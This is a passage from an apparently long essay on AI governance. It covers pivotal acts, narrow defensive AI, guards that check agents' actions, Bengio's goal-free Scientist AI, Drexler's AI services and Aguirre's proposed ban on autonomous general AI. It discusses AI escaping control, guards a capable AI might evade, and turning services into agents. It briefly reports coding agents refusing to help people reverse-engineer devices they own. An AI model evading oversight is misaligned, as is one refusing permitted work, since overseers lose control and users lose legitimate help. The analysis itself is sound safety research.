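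Critch argued that such a company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other institutions would not want to work with it, and its own staff would begin to distrust one another as it grew. If the company ever got a powerful AI, the staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor could defend itself. Meanwhile, former employees would tell competitors about the plan, and those competitors would race harder out of fear for their property and even their physical safety.

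Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race supports Critch. In it, the more the teams mind losing, the fewer precautions the leader takes, and a team that expects the winner to shut it down by force will mind losing very much. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly worried that planning to take over the world with the first AI gives people a reason to turn AI into a weapon.

Critch accepted stopping dangerous AI by force in an emergency, and thought humanity should have ways of disabling the hardware of an AI that had escaped or that an irresponsible country was building. But he objected to AI companies planning to do this themselves. He argued that long before a company has general AI, it will probably develop surprising abilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation.

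In a second essay two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity needed a large change of direction and that no weak AI could bring it about alone. But he thought many institutions could make the change together. He imagined an "AI immune system" in which computers everywhere became much more secure and a network of devices could physically disable any that were running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would each design, build or install part of it. He expected a gradual, shared effort to be safer and more practical than one laboratory's secret plan, though he did not predict that it would succeed.

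Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening such plans are.

Yudkowsky is right that a worldwide shutdown system means coercion, whoever builds it. But coercion under published rules is still less alarming than a surprise attack, because a country knows how to avoid it. Sabotage likewise deters rivals only if they know what would provoke it. Yudkowsky's reply also does not refute Critch's main point, because a company that keeps its plan secret still frightens its competitors once they hear of it.

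Other defenders of pivotal acts doubt that evidence would move governments. Governments have not agreed on a worldwide ban on laboratory experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though these experiments are easier to understand than AI and far less profitable. One reader of Critch's first essay wrote that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". In this view, people who favor acting alone have considered the alternative and given up on it. Some believe that a company acting alone is many times more likely to succeed, and that this outweighs all the harm Critch describes, but they haven't shown how they arrived at this.

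People who compare destroying the world's AI chips with persuading governments often leave out what happens afterwards. A company that destroyed the chips would make an enemy of every major government, and those governments could rebuild the factories. To prevent that, the company would need to defeat or control them indefinitely, which is much harder than destroying the chips and brings back all the problems of a world state. Persuading governments may be very difficult, but it is not obviously harder than controlling them.

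Events since 2022 partly support each side. Frightening demonstrations got outsiders' attention in 2026, as Critch expected, but none of the public measures that followed limits how fast companies may develop AI.

A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to the term "pivotal act" because it encourages people to look for heroic actions, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safer. Flying became safe through thousands of small changes, many of them made after crashes. Yudkowsky would answer that this works only when a disaster leaves people alive to investigate it.

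## Narrow AI for defence, and doing without general AI

Most uses of narrow AI against dangerous AI don't require anyone to take over the world. For example, a narrow system can help inspectors find a hidden data center, or stop a company's own AI agent before it does something harmful. Some writers go further and want people to build only narrow or tool-like systems, at least until we know how to make general AI safe.

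### Helping inspectors

Inspectors enforcing a limit on AI chips would have far more places to search than they could visit. Suppose a country has 20,000 large industrial buildings, and ten of them hide undeclared data centers. A program searches satellite images for heavy cooling equipment and new power lines. If it flags 90% of the hidden sites and 1% of the other buildings, it produces a list of about 209 buildings, nine of which hide data centers. A second program compares chip sales with the locations owners declare for their chips. If it flags 80% of the hidden sites on the list and 2% of the others, the list shrinks to about 11 buildings, seven of which hide data centers.

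The inspectors would still miss three of the ten. The two programs might also make the same mistakes, and a government that buried its cooling equipment and bought chips through a front company could evade both. But a false alarm leads only to a wasted visit, because people decide how to respond. Inspection is one of the safest jobs for AI because the programs don't need values or the ability to plan.

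Inspectors also need something to compare the images with. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that developers report the computing behind every model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train or runs at more than 10^18 operations a second, and estimate the energy and money that each output takes. The reports would start as quarterly good-faith estimates and eventually become figures that anyone could verify with cryptography. Inspectors would then have reason to visit a site that reports 2,000 H100 chips but draws ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000.

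### When defenders gain more than attackers

A better tool for finding flaws in software helps both the software's owners and attackers. Who benefits more depends largely on who uses it first.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a tool finds each one with a probability of 50%. An attacker who gets there first finds about 50. If the developer goes first and repairs what the tool finds, the attacker finds about half of the remaining 50, or 25. With a tool that finds 90% of flaws, the attacker finds 90 by going first and only nine by going second. Developers can usually go first, because they have the program before anyone else does and can read its source code. (If the attacker's tool finds exactly the same flaws as the developer's, nothing is left for the attacker.)

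An attacker may need only one flaw. Even if the tool finds 99% of the flaws, an attacker who searches afterwards has a 63% chance of finding at least one. At 99.9%, the chance is about 10%. Users also have to install the repairs, and attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, so anyone who delays installing it is in more danger than before.

The best public test was the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The teams' AI systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws that the organizers had planted. They found 54 and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced repairs for 11. The average task cost about $152, far less than an expert would charge. The results are encouraging, but the systems found flaws more easily than they repaired them, and attackers only need to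 find them.

AI companies can try to keep the tools away from attackers, but this also affects people with good reasons to use them, because someone who wants to check a security camera for flaws makes much the same request as a burglar. *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices* (Linford, 2026) reports that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex began refusing to help owners reverse-engineer their own devices.

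In biology, defenders do best where everything has to go through a few organisations. The 2025 patch for DNA screening was useful because a company that installs it checks every order it receives. Protecting the human body against a disease takes longer, so once one is spreading, narrow AI can at first help most by detecting it early, for example by searching sewage samples for unfamiliar genetic sequences. If infections double every four days, health authorities that act 12 days earlier face one eighth as many cases. This tool is also of little use to an attacker, unlike a program that finds software flaws.

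### Guards for other AIs

A guard checks each action an AI agent proposes before the agent takes it. The simplest guards apply fixed rules, such as "no refund above $500 without a manager's approval". *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested such rules on agents with specialized jobs. Without a guard, the agents broke at least one checkable rule in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model and the job. With the guard, they couldn't break these rules, and they did their jobs at least as well.

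No program can check "do nobody any harm" in the same way. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which is which. If a policy has no such algorithm, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't show how often a good but imperfect guard would make mistakes.

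Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants a guard that can estimate the risk of any kind of harm. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI. They think an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals and could act only by answering questions with probabilities.

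One part of the system would propose theories to explain the available data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The other would answer questions by averaging over all the theories. Suppose an AI agent in a hospital wants to update the software on the drug pumps overnight:

| Theory | Weight | Chance that the update harms a patient | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
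| The pumps restart normally | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Some pumps restart slowly | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Some pumps lose their settings | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The total risk is about 2.6%. If the hospital blocks anything above 1%, the guard stops the update, whereas a system that relied only on the most likely theory would approve it. Scientist AI would interpret its instructions the same way. If "harm" might reasonably include a delay in treatment, it would take that meaning into account too, so the designers would not have to settle every meaning in advance.

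Most of the design aims to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. Its training would never reward it for what happens after people read its predictions. It would also learn from text labelled with who said what. If a post claimed that nobody should ever switch off an AI, the data would record that somebody wrote it, and the system would have to explain that fact rather than imitate the post. A theory with a hidden agenda would start with less weight because it is longer. Each extra bit halves a theory's initial weight, so ten extra bits would divide it by 1,024.

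*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, such training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, the predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If that took 20 independent errors, each with a 10% chance, the probability would be one in 10^20. Errors with a common cause would be much more likely to occur together, so the argument also depends on training not pushing the errors in the same direction.

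The proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people misusing an honest predictor. Bengio and colleagues also list requirements for the labelling step but don't give a finished algorithm. Somebody still has to sort an enormous amount of text into claims and facts without making mistakes that matter.

Nobody has built a complete Scientist AI. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build one. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff and had not decided what its final product would be, according to Patriquin (2026) in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia the same month. In September the Canadian and German governments gave it C$300 million, partly for a computing center in Canada, according to Soltys (2026) in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million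 backing from Canada and Germany*. The first working products are expected in 2027, starting with a guard for other companies' models, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

The early version would lack most of the protections in the full design, because the short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model, which learned by imitating people.

Bengio and his colleagues accept that a guard must be at least as capable as the AI it watches, or the AI may get around it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more basic objection, asking why anyone with such a guard would still use the untrusted AI. One answer is that companies are building agents anyway, and somebody has to watch them. Another is to accept the point and let the predictor do the thinking, while a simple program that people can inspect carries out its suggestions. A careful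 developer must therefore either build a second system as capable as the first or replace the first. That could add a great deal to the alignment tax, though a shared guard would spread the cost over many companies.

### Services instead of an agent

Eric Drexler doubted that anyone needed a general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task. A company that wants a new engine could use one service to produce designs and another to test them in simulation, and its engineers would choose among the results. Drexler's example of a safe service is translation, which could become superhuman without having the goal of controlling the world.

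One of the services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do any task that a general AI could. AI could speed up AI research this way, because research, like other work, consists of tasks. Drexler concluded that general agents "offer no compelling value". He was predicting and recommending a way of building AI, and did not rely on a ban.

Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, does want a ban, but only on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems that lack at least one of these:

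| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding program | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | No | No | Yes |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limited personal assistant | Yes | Yes | No |
| System that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full general AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The developers of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove they had been careless. They could avoid this by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre would also cap the computing behind any model at 10^27 operations, and the speed at which it runs at 10^20 operations a second. At 10^15 operations a second each, 100,000 H100 chips would take nearly four months to reach the first cap. That cap is a thousand times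 higher than the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so it would allow much more capable models than the treaty would.

The proposal is harder to apply in December 2026 than it was in March 2025. The leading models now often finish a day's skilled work without help, so they already have the forbidden combination or are close to it. The proposal was originally a plan not to build something, but it may now require companies to withdraw or weaken products that people use.

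### What people would give up

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best case for stopping at narrow AI. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its building blocks, a job that could take biologists months or years in the laboratory. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, as outsiders estimate, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10^20. Even MIRI's much stricter draft would allow that much computing without a permit.

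But AlphaFold doesn't choose a disease to work on, read the literature or plan a clinical trial. Suppose a new drug takes ten years: one to work out the shape of a protein, three to find and improve a suitable molecule, and six to test it on patients. If a narrow tool makes the first step almost instant, the drug takes nine years. If a general AI also does the second step ten times as fast, it takes 6.3. Patients would then wait 2.7 years longer with only the narrow tool. This assumes that neither kind of AI shortens the trials, but a superintelligence might find faster ways to test drugs, which would make the difference larger.

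Other narrow tools could recover part of the difference. Bengio and colleagues describe a system that proposes experiments for people to run, favoring those that best distinguish between competing theories. If one theory gives a result a 90% chance and its rival gives it 10%, the experiment would help people choose between them, but it wouldn't if both give it 50%. Bengio and colleagues also suggest training specialized systems on the output of a more general predictor that has no goals.

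Aguirre calls the delay "a real cost", but says that people can still get most of the benefits later, whereas a disaster might be permanent. This argument is persuasive for a healthy 30-year-old but much less so for someone dying now. Bostrom's case against long delays also applies here, and gets stronger the longer the ban lasts.

### Whether tools can stay tools

General models now do many specialized jobs better or more cheaply than specialized ones, so a company that stuck to narrow AI might lose its customers. Aguirre's partial answer is that a developer could spend half its computing budget on a general model and the other half training it to excel in one field. Companies already make small, specialized models from large ones to save money. Drexler similarly separates the knowledge a system contains from the tasks it does. A translation service may contain a lot of medical and legal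 knowledge, because that improves its translations, and still only translate.

This answers the question of performance well, but it makes the rules harder to enforce. The small model often depends on someone having already built the large one. It also takes much less further training to repurpose a service with broad knowledge than a chess program. Aguirre points out that even driving turned out to need a wide understanding of the world, so a "narrow" system may have more general ability than the name suggests.

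People can also join limited services into an agent with a short program that gets the next step towards a goal from one service, has another carry it out, and feeds the result back to the first. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could do this with Scientist AI, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and then doing it. Aguirre admits it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests systems that are poor at long-term planning or avoid questions about what to do. Drexler acknowledges that services could help people build dangerous agents, but expects those agents to appear in a world that already has superintelligent services to defend it. That helps only if the defenders get those services well before the first dangerous agent appears, and today agents and services are improving together.

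The demand for autonomy is the best-supported objection. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that society hasn't rejected autonomous agents, though some people predicted it would unless there was a credible way to make them safe. Customers want an assistant that finishes the job, and asking permission at every step is slow. Drexler's prediction that agents would have little to offer looks wrong for everyday work. His prediction that competition would give people little reason to hand *strategic* decisions to AI has held up better, since executives still mostly set the goals.

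Aguirre would steer buyers towards safer AI by making companies liable for the damage their systems do, which would make risky systems more expensive. Suppose an autonomous agent saves a customer $2 million a year compared with a tool that asks permission, but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year. The customer will buy the agent if strangers bear that damage, but if the maker has to pay for it, the maker would need to charge more than the agent saves. Patriquin reports that major insurance companies have balked at covering losses from AI, which suggests they take such risks seriously. Liability still can't deter a company from causing a disaster far larger than it could pay for, and Aguirre says that large risks to the public need licenses and regulators as well.

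Defensive tools have a different weakness. They often protect only the people who install them. If companies that screen DNA orders handle 95% of the market, a murderer can order from the companies that handle the other 5%. A guard doesn't help if a developer leaves it off, and the most careless developers are the most likely to do that. Bengio and his colleagues agree that technical measures are not enough, and call for laws and treaties as well.

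The severity of this weakness depends on where people put the defense. A browser that updates itself protects millions of users who have never heard of the flaws it fixes. Aguirre wants a national effort to rewrite existing software in a form that AI tools can prove secure, which would also protect people from agents without guards. The work would be expensive and take years, but a country could start without its rivals' consent.
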